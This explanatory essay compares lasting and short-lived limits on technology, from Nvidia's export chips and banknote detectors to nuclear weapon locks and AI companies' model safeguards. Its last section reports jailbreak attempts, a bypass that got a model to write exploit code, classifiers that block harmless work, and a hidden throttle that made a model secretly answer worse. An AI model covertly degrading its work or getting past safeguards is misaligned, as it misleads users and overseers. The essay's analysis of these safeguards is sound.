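The H20 was almost the reverse of the H800, with slow arithmetic but full-speed links. Its memory was also faster than the H100's. This made it a poor chip for training but a good one for inference (running a finished model). To write each word, a model has to read most or all of its active parameters from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed.

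Nobody is publicly known to have restored the H800's full link speed or the H20's full computing speed. Nvidia disables parts of these chips in the hardware itself, whereas its cryptocurrency-mining limiter used software to slow parts that still worked. Chinese customers looked for other ways to get computing power.

### How DeepSeek trained on slow links

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek says this took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, excluding earlier research and trial runs. It also used H800s to train R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous a month later, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs*.

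V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of one). It keeps most of them in small networks called experts, spread over many servers, and sends each token to a few of these. DeepSeek found that moving the tokens around would take about as long as the arithmetic. Its technical report describes several remedies:

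1. The model may send a token to experts on at most four servers. The token crosses the network between servers, which carries 50 gigabytes a second, and then travels to the right chips over the links inside the server. DeepSeek puts the speed of those links at 160 gigabytes a second. (Nvidia's figure of 400 is a theoretical maximum that counts both directions.)
2. A schedule called DualPipe has each chip calculate for one batch of data while it sends and receives another.
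3. Of the 132 processing units on each chip, 20 do nothing but move data. DeepSeek's engineers programmed them partly in a low-level language to make this faster.

This resembles a bypass, although the links stayed slow. DeepSeek paid for the engineering once, could apply it to every chip at almost no extra cost, and published the method for others to use. Its work shows that good programmers could train a strong model despite the limit that the 2022 rule had encouraged.

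The limit may still have slowed DeepSeek's training. Nobody has published a matching run on H100s, and DeepSeek used 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, or 15%, to move data, though some of them would have been doing that on an H100 too. Part of the work also dealt with a different bottleneck, the network between servers. That network was no slower than the one American companies commonly used with H100s, and they have to economise on it as well.

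V3 also provides little evidence about chips with slow arithmetic, because the H800 calculates as fast as an H100. DeepSeek's success is therefore better evidence against the 2022 rule than against the 2023 one, which had banned H800 exports to China more than a year before V3 came out.

### Relaxed in Washington, refused in Beijing

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 as well, which halted sales. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue.

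China's internet regulator then summoned Nvidia in July over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, including location tracking, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoor. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July, but sold about $650 million worth elsewhere.

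On 8 December 2025 President Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 if the US government received 25%, as JD Supra reports. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, not a chip slowed for export, and its TPP is nearly seven times the H20's.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the bureau reviews applications to export AI chips to China, starting on 15 January. Before then, the bureau presumed it would refuse them. It now judges each application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 on the bureau's measure of processing performance and has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed both limits. An American laboratory has to test a sample of each shipment, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the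 chips remotely.

The policy also limits quantity. An exporter can send China at most half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to US customers, and American orders come first. The US government has largely replaced limits on each chip's performance with a limit on the number of chips.

This time Beijing held up the sales. A January note in Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, quotes David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, as saying that China was "rejecting" the H200. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing let several large internet companies have about 10,000 chips each but did not approve large imports. By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026),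 a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

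DeepSeek had worked around a limit that was still in force. With the H20 and H200, the US government relaxed the limit, and the Chinese government then turned down much of what the US had allowed. Chinese companies still wanted American chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price.

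### Smuggled and rented chips

Other customers bought unrestricted chips on the black market. Estimates of how many vary widely because smugglers conceal their sales. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist used press investigations and other public evidence to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

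The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 halt. It relied on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade. Court cases provide firmer evidence but cover only the smugglers who were caught. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described one network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

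CSIS gives a much higher figure, saying that over a million "intentionally downgraded" Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. It attributes the figure to unnamed analysts and does not explain how they reached it. Nvidia could also legally sell downgraded chips to China for most of that time, so the figure is an unreliable measure of smuggling.

Prices suggest that smuggling falls well short of demand. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier, according to a person quoted by AsiaOne. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips, which the US has not approved for China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

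Chinese companies have probably gained more computing power by renting chips abroad than by smuggling them in. A company can, for example, run its work in a Malaysian data centre on chips that it couldn't legally import. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that China will get computing power equal to about a million H100s this way in 2026, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

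That forecast came out in October, and in November the US government restricted the practice. Exporters now need a licence to ship AI chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). The rule, which took effect immediately, also makes it harder for data centres elsewhere to serve Chinese customers. It is too early to tell how much renting it will stop.

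### The dispute over Chinese rivals

Supporters of strict controls argue that computing power is the main thing China lacks. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, believes three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. That would help Chinese companies close the gap with American models and compete with American data centres abroad. So supporters of strict controls think even a slowed chip helps China, and the US should allow exports only of chips too weak to matter.

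Opponents reply that every chip Nvidia cannot sell leaves a customer for Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that American companies competing abroad would help hold back Chinese rivals. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export controls, made a similar case for the H200 in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), saying its sale would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". CSIS adds that Beijing has used the controls to justify large investments in Chinese chip companies such as Biren and Moore Threads.

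A slowed chip is supposed to be a compromise that earns money for Nvidia and takes customers from Huawei without giving China the best hardware. This works only while the slowed chip is better than what Huawei sells. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that Huawei's Ascend 910C does about 76% as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100. That is about five times as much as the slowed H20 does. By 2025 customers were buying the H20 for its memory, its links to other chips and Nvidia's software, and the limit set in 2023 had become much more restrictive compared with what Huawei offered.

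#### How much Huawei can make

Huawei's bigger problem is quantity. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, delivers about half as much computing power as Nvidia's H100 and a seventh as much as its B300. (The 950 scores lower than the older 910C, probably because the two comparisons use different numerical precisions.) Altogether, Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

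| Source of computing power for China | Approximate size, in H100s |
|---|---|
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 750,000 |
| Rented abroad in 2026 | 1,000,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 |
| Smuggled in 2024, middle estimate | 140,000 chips of various types |

The first row assumes that all of Huawei's chips perform like the Ascend 950. None of these numbers is precise, but Huawei clearly cannot yet replace everything that Chinese companies get from Nvidia by other routes.

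The Council on Foreign Relations is even more pessimistic about Huawei, claiming that a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Somala and Bye's estimate, because a hundredfold increase from their 2026 figure would take Huawei to four times Nvidia's output for that year. The Council probably started from a much lower figure for Huawei, and its claim now looks exaggerated.

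Cottier and Bye used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They estimate from the rooftop cooling equipment and Huawei's chip sales that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2. The H200s held in Hong Kong could supply seven data centres the size of Horinger.

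Horinger also uses a lot of electricity for the work it does. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power for its computing equipment at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing. Nvidia's H100 servers need at most about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and its newer ones are more efficient. The extra power raises Huawei's costs, but China has plenty of electricity, so power limits Huawei less than the shortage of chips does.

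That shortage comes mainly from other export controls. The US and its allies restrict sales of the machines that make the densest chips, and Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. So the American lead in hardware is good evidence that controls on chipmaking work, but weaker evidence that reducing the speed of finished chips works.

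Huawei can't make enough chips for its existing customers, which also weakens the argument that export controls build it up, at least for now. It gains little from having more customers, although the guaranteed sales may pay for research that helps it later.

Some of Huawei's success depended on foreign factories too. CSIS reports allegations that Huawei used front companies to get more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's chips. Cottier and Bye count 907,000 sales of Huawei's 910C and 600,000 of its predecessor, the 910B, by March 2026. Each 910C contains two pieces of processor silicon and each 910B contains one, so these sales needed about 2.4 million pieces. If the allegations are right, TSMC could have made most of them.

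#### What Chinese companies do with Huawei's chips

Chinese companies first used Huawei's chips mainly for inference. The South China Morning Post reported that Huawei adapted its whole line of Ascend systems to run DeepSeek's V4 within hours of the model's release in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek expected to cut the price of V4-Pro, the larger version, later that year as Huawei made more of its new Ascend 950 chips, which suggests that the chips were in short supply.

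Training is harder to move to Chinese chips, because it requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they could get them, for at least a few more years. But Chinese developers can now train large models without them. Tom's Hardware reports that a team led by Huawei used at least 1,000 of its 910C chips for post-training, the later stage that refines a model's behaviour, on a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Huawei also did all the pretraining, the earlier and much larger stage, for a 505-billion-parameter model on its older 910B chips, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026).

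Beijing's import policy also separates training from inference. Officials told companies in July 2026 that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should favour Chinese chips for inference, according to a report cited by AsiaOne. The Chinese government can reserve customers for Huawei whatever Washington allows, although Nvidia's supporters had hoped that permission to sell would win those customers back. Beijing had been promoting Chinese chips since long before 2022, so it might well have steered customers towards them eventually without American controls, though probably not while its companies had so few alternatives.

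## Two limits that lasted: banknote detection and nuclear weapon locks

Governments have changed the limits on Nvidia's export chips every year or two, but some other limits have lasted for decades. Colour photocopiers were already blocking copies of many banknotes by 2002, and the United States has put coded locks on nuclear weapons since the early 1960s.

### Rings for photocopiers

Banknotes have long carried fine patterns that come out visibly wrong in a low-resolution copy. Modern copiers are too sharp for this to work (Murdoch 2006, *Software detection of banknote images*). In the early 1990s the central banks of the G10, a group of rich countries, set up a study group on colour copiers and scanners, according to Currency News. Copier makers later built in a detector for a pattern of small rings on the notes.

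Kuhn (2002) identified the pattern at the University of Cambridge and described it in *The EURion Constellation*. It is a fixed arrangement of five circles, each a millimetre across, repeated many times on a note. The circles are usually yellow, which people hardly notice but which shows up clearly in the blue channel of a colour scan. On one American $20 bill, they are the zeros of tiny yellow "20"s scattered over the background. A contributor to a cryptography mailing list reports in *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers* that one copier reacted to five circles on an otherwise blank sheet as it would to a banknote.

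### A detector for home computers

By 2000 forgers could use a scanner, a home computer and an inkjet printer instead of a copier. The G10 governors approved work on a second system that May, and a consortium called the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group developed it. Digimarc, an American company specialising in hidden digital marks, wrote the detection software, and the central banks gave it free to hardware and software makers.

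Murdoch (2004), in *Software Detection of Currency*, tested the detector by opening altered pictures of banknotes in the image editors Adobe Photoshop and Jasc Paint Shop Pro. Both still recognised a £10 note after he had blanked out all the rings, so the software was detecting something else. According to Currency News, this is a digital watermark hidden in the note's artwork. Murdoch also found that the programs processed ordinary pictures and obvious banknotes quickly but took a few seconds longer on borderline cases. He suspected that the detector runs a series of tests and stops once the result is clear.

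The central banks print the notes, so they could add a mark for the detector to find. This gave them an advantage over Nvidia, whose driver had to recognise cryptocurrency mining from the way a program behaved. The mark probably helps to explain why the detector makes so few mistakes. Murdoch could not get it to react to anything that wasn't a banknote. Adobe had rejected earlier versions because they raised too many false alarms.

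### What adoption cost the makers

Adobe, the leading maker of graphics software, put the detector into Photoshop CS without telling its customers. It admitted this in January 2004, after a user complained that the program behaved strangely with a picture of a $20 bill. CBS News' *Secret Software Angers Customers* reports that Ulead, a rival, also blocked images of banknotes, while Microsoft said Windows had no such feature. The central banks would not name the other companies that took part.

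Bradner (2004) pointed out in *Cisco next time?* that no law required Adobe to do this. But the European Union was considering a formal proposal to make such detectors compulsory, which may have encouraged companies to volunteer. Adobe and Jasc described the detector as optional and told Murdoch or the press that they never saw its source code. Gene Spafford, a security expert at Purdue University, told CBS News that Adobe should have informed its customers prominently, and wondered how closely the company had been able to examine software it was shipping.

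Customers filled Adobe's message boards with complaints about censorship, and many feared that the company would block other kinds of pictures next. Foster (2004), an email to US Federal Reserve colleagues titled *Cat's out of the bag*, passed on a message from Adobe's Kevin Connor, who wrote that the outcry had taken "a little longer than I expected". Connor also drafted a reply to customers, arguing that Photoshop's users benefited from the detector too, because nobody compensates people who unknowingly accept a fake note.

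A few people had good reason to complain. The Register's *Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users* (2004) quotes Jason Sheldon, a designer who had the Bank of England's written permission to reproduce its notes but could not open images of them in Photoshop. Adobe said such users should ask the central bank for official images, which Photoshop would open.

The detector had almost no effect on other users. Adobe said it slowed Photoshop by "just a fraction of a second". If one Photoshop CS buyer in 10,000 had chosen another program because of the detector, Adobe would have lost one $649 sale out of every $6.49 million in sales. A rival could gain very little by leaving the detector out.

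Biddle and colleagues expected few manufacturers to put copyright detectors in media players unless a law required it. Banknote detection spread without such a law. The technology was much the same, but hardly anyone wants to copy money, compared with the millions of people who wanted to copy films.

### Whether it reduced counterfeiting

The share of counterfeit US bills made digitally rose from 1% in 1995 to 40% in 2002, according to government figures in *Currency Detector Easy to Defeat* (2004). By 2004, nearly all fakes in Canada came from home computers and inkjet printers, a Bank of Canada official told CBS News. These figures explain why central banks wanted a detector, but they date from before it could have had much effect.

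Since then the central banks have said that their technology deters counterfeiting and that overall levels of counterfeiting remain low. They do not seem to have published a comparison that separates the effect of the detector from the effect of better notes. New note designs arrived at about the same time, so even a sharp fall in counterfeiting would be hard to attribute to the software. The banks are at least satisfied enough to keep paying for it, as Digimarc (2022) announced that they had extended its contract to the end of 2029.

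The detector is easy to get around. In Murdoch's tests, moderate rotation or resizing hid part of a £20 note from it. He also thought a programmer could fairly easily patch an editor to skip the check. A forger could also use an older program, or a free one like GIMP, whose code anybody can read and change.

Yet there seems to have been no market for bypasses like the one for Fast400, the program that lifted IBM's governor. Fast400's customers were ordinary companies that wanted to do more of their daily work. A banknote bypass would appeal mainly to forgers, who risk prison and still have to imitate the paper, the watermark and the feel of a real note. The central banks also don't need the detector to stop professionals. Bruce Schneier, who compared the door locks described earlier, told CBS News that the detector "stops the casual counterfeiter". That is only his judgement, but casual forgers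 had become a large part of the problem, at least in Canada, where the Bank of Canada official described a shift from highly skilled counterfeiters to people who only needed to know how to use a PC.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon needs a much stronger lock, because one failure could be catastrophic. In 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons in several European countries for its NATO allies to use in a war. Only the president could authorise their use, but little prevented an ally from using them without his approval. That December a congressional committee toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. On one runway they found a fully armed aircraft with an allied pilot in the cockpit, and the only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine.

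Agnew had recently heard about a coded switch from engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001) explains that Sandia was trying to prevent accidents. A missile warhead can stay unarmed until it senses the forces of a launch, but a nuclear demolition charge has no comparably distinctive event to detect, so the switch required a coded electrical signal instead. Agnew realised that the switch could also stop anyone without the code from using a weapon, including the people guarding it.

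The device became known as a permissive action link, or PAL. Early versions interrupted the weapon's arming circuit until two people had each entered their half of the code. The switch then took between half a minute and two and a half minutes to open.

American commanders strongly opposed the locks. According to Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, they resented the suggestion that the president could not trust them and feared that a lock might fail or cause delay in a war. Sandia had called the device a "prescribed" action link, but Stevens reports that the armed services insisted on "permissive".

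President Kennedy ordered PALs for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands on 6 June 1962, and the programme received $23 million. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims in a memo attached to The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962):

1. Stop a single deranged person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
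3. Prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or a battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to anybody who seized it.

Wiesner thought the available locks would help with the first and third aims. He warned that they could not fully achieve the fourth, because someone who captured a weapon might bypass the lock. He recommended research on weapons that would destroy themselves if anyone tried to bypass it.

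The generals eventually accepted PALs because the locks also let them keep small nuclear weapons close to the front line in West Germany without giving the Soviet army a usable bomb if it overran the position.

### Making a bypass useless

Technicians could have wired around the first PALs fairly easily, so designers moved the lock deep inside the weapon and surrounded it with a protective skin. If somebody breaks the skin or enters too many wrong codes, the weapon disables itself and has to go back to the factory. Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied the public record on PALs, found no sign that anyone could bypass the newest type, though nearly all the technical detail is secret. Some designs for AI chips would rely on similar tamper resistance.

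Sandia also had its own staff attack the locks. The first switch turned noisily, and engineers worried that the sound might reveal the code. Stevens reports that specialists at a National Security Agency facility spent about two weeks trying to pick a prototype and failed. John Kane, a Sandia engineer, still had doubts, and after some "highly imaginative experiments" he found a way to pick it.

By the earlier formula, a bypass that is expensive to develop is worthwhile only if people can use it on many units. That condition doesn't protect nuclear weapons, because a thief who wants one bomb needs to succeed only once. The designers therefore had to make the first bypass almost impossible. If a weapon disables itself, an attacker also learns little that he can try on the next one.

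The locks spread slowly despite Kennedy's order. In 1974 some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had none, and in 1981 half of the PALs were still mechanical combination locks. The Navy mostly relied on procedures that required many of a submarine's crew to act together, but by 1997 it had added a technical control to its submarine missiles.

### The code of eight zeros

The United States also put coded controls on launching its Minuteman missiles, which are kept in underground silos on American soil. Bellovin (2004) points out in *The secret code is 00000000* that these controls are separate from PALs. A PAL is part of the warhead and stops it from exploding, whereas a launch control stops the missile from leaving its silo.

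Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s who later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had "quietly decided" to set the launch code to eight zeros. His essay is reproduced in *CDI.ORG is now owned by a domain squatter* (2013). His checklist required him to make sure that nobody had dialled in any other digit. In Blair's account, the command worried far less about an unauthorised launch than about the lock delaying a real one. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, was furious when Blair told him.

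The House Armed Services Committee later asked whether this was true. The military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. According to a 1973 manual, the panel's eight dials would normally be set to 00000000. The launch checklist has no step for entering a code. A crew member only had to turn a switch to send the enabling code to the missiles. In 1977 the command replaced the panels, and from then on crews had to enter a code that would arrive with the launch order.

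The manual can be read in the Air Force's favour, since the zeros may have been the resting position of the dials while the panel stored a different code. But this would not have made the lock any more useful. Blair quotes a declassified official history that describes the 1977 change as "removing the launch enable code" from the launch centre. So whatever its digits were, the code had been in the same room as the people it was supposed to restrain. Two officers still had to act together, but the equipment could not check whether their superiors had authorised a launch.

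Wiesner had foreseen this possibility for PALs. In 1962 he offered the reassurance that commanders could give the combination to the American officer guarding a weapon and so "revert to the state of readiness and control that exists today".

Blair attributes the 1977 change to money. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer launch crews working more frequent shifts, and it planned to let one officer sleep while the other kept watch. That weakened the rule that two people must always be present, so the command needed a lock that worked. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command now supply the codes.

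### Why both survived

| | Banknote detection | Nuclear weapon locks |
|---|---|---|
| Burden on legitimate users | Almost none, except for a few designers | Risk of delay or failure in a war |
| Suppliers | Many makers, nearly all private | One government and its laboratories |
| Who can permit a legitimate use | Central banks, by supplying official images | Senior commanders, by sending a code |
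| What a rival gains by omitting the limit | Very few extra customers | Perhaps a faster launch, at the price of weaker control |

Banknote detection could survive with weak technology and many suppliers because so few people wanted to do what it prevented. The people who had to work with PALs, by contrast, disliked them intensely and for a serious reason, but they worked for the setter. An officer who thought the lock dangerous could not buy his weapons from another supplier, as IBM's or Intel's customers sometimes could. He could only argue, delay or, if Blair is right, leave the lock in place and make the code worthless.

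Having one body control the supply therefore kept the locks on the weapons but did not ensure that the locks worked. The launch lock became effective once Strategic Air Command had its own use for it, much as the generals had accepted PALs to move weapons forward.

Competition with the Soviet Union did not remove the locks either. The United States offered the Soviets the technology in 1971, because Americans would be safer if no Soviet officer could launch a missile on his own. A company would hardly offer its rivals a feature that gave it an edge. The Soviets declined, preferring to have the military, the KGB and political officers watch one another. Their refusal gave the United States little reason to drop its own locks, which were meant to stop thieves, allies and American troops from using the weapons without authorization.

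## Limits AI companies place on their own models

Customers of the leading American AI companies send requests over the internet to models that run on computers the companies control, so they can't patch the models the way AS/400 owners patched their machines with Fast400. This gives the companies more control over their limits than IBM or Nvidia had.

### Where a limit can sit

A developer can leave some text, such as material on cyberattacks, out of the data a model learns from. Later in training, it can teach the model to refuse certain requests. The developer can also run a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that checks the model's inputs and outputs. A classifier may block a request or hand it to a weaker model, a practice developers call fallback. Finally, the developer can restrict who can use the model.

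| Where the limit sits | How the company can lift it | How users try to get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Train the model on what it left out | Supply the missing material themselves |
| Trained refusals | Train the model again | Reword the request |
| Classifier | Switch it off, for everyone or for chosen customers | Disguise the request from the classifier as well as the model |
| Access | Approve more customers | Open false accounts or buy from resellers |

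If a model is hosted, meaning it runs on computers controlled by the company or its partners, only the company can officially lift any of these limits. Users who want to get around them mostly have to rely on the wording of their prompts, and a prompt that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. When the company closes a gap, the fix applies to everyone at once. Nvidia could not do this with its mining limiter, because miners whose software worked had no reason to update.

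Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. They can leave out any separate classifier the developer used to filter requests or responses, and the developer can no longer control who uses the model. Limits trained into the model remain in the copy, but further training can weaken them.

### One model under two names

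In April 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend important software, because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version followed less than three months after the company judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

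That version, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights. Fable has extra classifiers and is open to everyone, while Mythos runs without some of them and went at first to the organisations that already had the preview. Mythos therefore shows much of what Fable could do without its classifiers.

Anthropic charged the same price for the model with and without the limit, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, whereas IBM and Tesla charged more for the unrestricted version of a product. To have the limit removed, Anthropic's customers have to convince the company that they will use the model responsibly, rather than pay more.

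When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The same happens with suspected distillation, using a model's answers to train a competing one. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. At launch, Anthropic reported that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. It admitted that some of the rerouted requests would be harmless, and for the time being it rerouted most questions about biology and chemistry.

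#### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, includes both versions' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks.

| Model | Score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.3% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

Fable fell back to Opus in 20.9% of its attempts. Mythos beat Opus by 5.3 points and Fable beat it by only 1.6, so the safeguards removed about 70% of Fable's advantage on this test. They also cut its lead over GPT-5.5, a rival's model, from 4.6 points to 0.9. On SWE-bench Pro, another programming test, they made almost no difference (80.3% against 80%), so the limit affected customers very unevenly.

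The gap persisted in the next version. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench. He or she attributes the difference to cyber safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to hacking.

The classifiers also require Anthropic to keep customers' prompts and answers for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it normally doesn't store. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Microsoft restricted its staff's use of Fable for this reason. A safeguard can evidently deter a large customer even if that customer never asks about anything dangerous.

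#### A bypass and its price

Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. A universal jailbreak would be close to what Biddle and colleagues called "break-once, break everywhere", except that the company could still block it later. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent all such jailbreaks, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before many people use them.

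Within days, Amazon researchers found a narrower bypass. They prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

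Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

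Fable was unavailable for 19 days because the government thought Anthropic's limit on it was too weak, and the company lost sales during that time. Competition gives most makers a reason to loosen a limit, but this episode worked rather like the fine in the repeated-game example, by making weak safeguards more expensive than strict ones.

Since then Anthropic has loosened some of the limits. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code and produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The company also invites biomedical and cybersecurity organisations to apply for access to Mythos, and it had expanded both programmes by the release of version 5.2 in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Through these updates, Anthropic has kept the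 basic arrangement of a guarded public version and a less guarded private one.

Anthropic also makes it more expensive to try to bypass its safeguards. *Refusals and fallback*, its guide for programmers, explains that Anthropic charges for some requests that the classifiers refuse before the model has answered, to disrupt large-scale bypass attempts. The charge applies to biology, for example, but not to cybersecurity. Anthropic charges only in categories where it has measured few false alarms.

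### The throttle that users couldn't see

Fable 5 launched with one more limit, on requests about building frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day. These included requests about pretraining software, systems for training across many chips, and AI chip design. Anthropic described the limit in the model's 319-page system card and wrote that it would "not be visible to the user".

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserves the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. Fable would not fall back to another model. It would keep answering, less effectively, and Anthropic named three methods that it might use:

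1. Prompt modification changes the request before the model reads it.
2. Steering vectors are sets of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
3. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of parameters to change how the model behaves, without retraining all of it.

This limit was a throttle rather than a block, and it was hard to build. Anthropic reports that early prototypes repeatedly made the model's reasoning fail. The company estimated that the throttle would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

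#### Why Anthropic hid it

Anthropic explained its choice only after the protests began. Users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, so the safeguard has to be made robust, and that takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower and so make fewer mistakes. Anthropic chose an invisible one because it wanted to release Fable quickly, according to a company message that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

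This argument is partly right. ETSI's secret ciphers lasted for decades partly because users didn't know there was anything to complain about. But Anthropic disclosed its throttle on the first day and hid only the individual cases, so people complained anyway. A researcher whose harmless request triggered the throttle by mistake would also have been worse off than one who saw a notice, because he might have abandoned a good idea when Fable's deliberately poor code didn't work.

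#### The objections and the reversal

Protests began within hours, some from people who usually support Anthropic on safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called the policy "secret sabotage". He thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on models with public weights, called the concealment "appalling".

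In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert called the visible limits on cybersecurity and biology frustrating but accepted them because Anthropic was consistent and open about them. He asked why Anthropic had not built the same kind of classifier for AI research, and suspected that the hidden throttle had more to do with protecting the company's lead. He also argued that a model which secretly becomes less intelligent is misaligned, meaning it doesn't do what its users intend.

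Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after the launch. It apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". From that week, flagged requests were visibly redirected to Opus 4.8, as requests about hacking already were. The company warned that the change might cause more false alarms.

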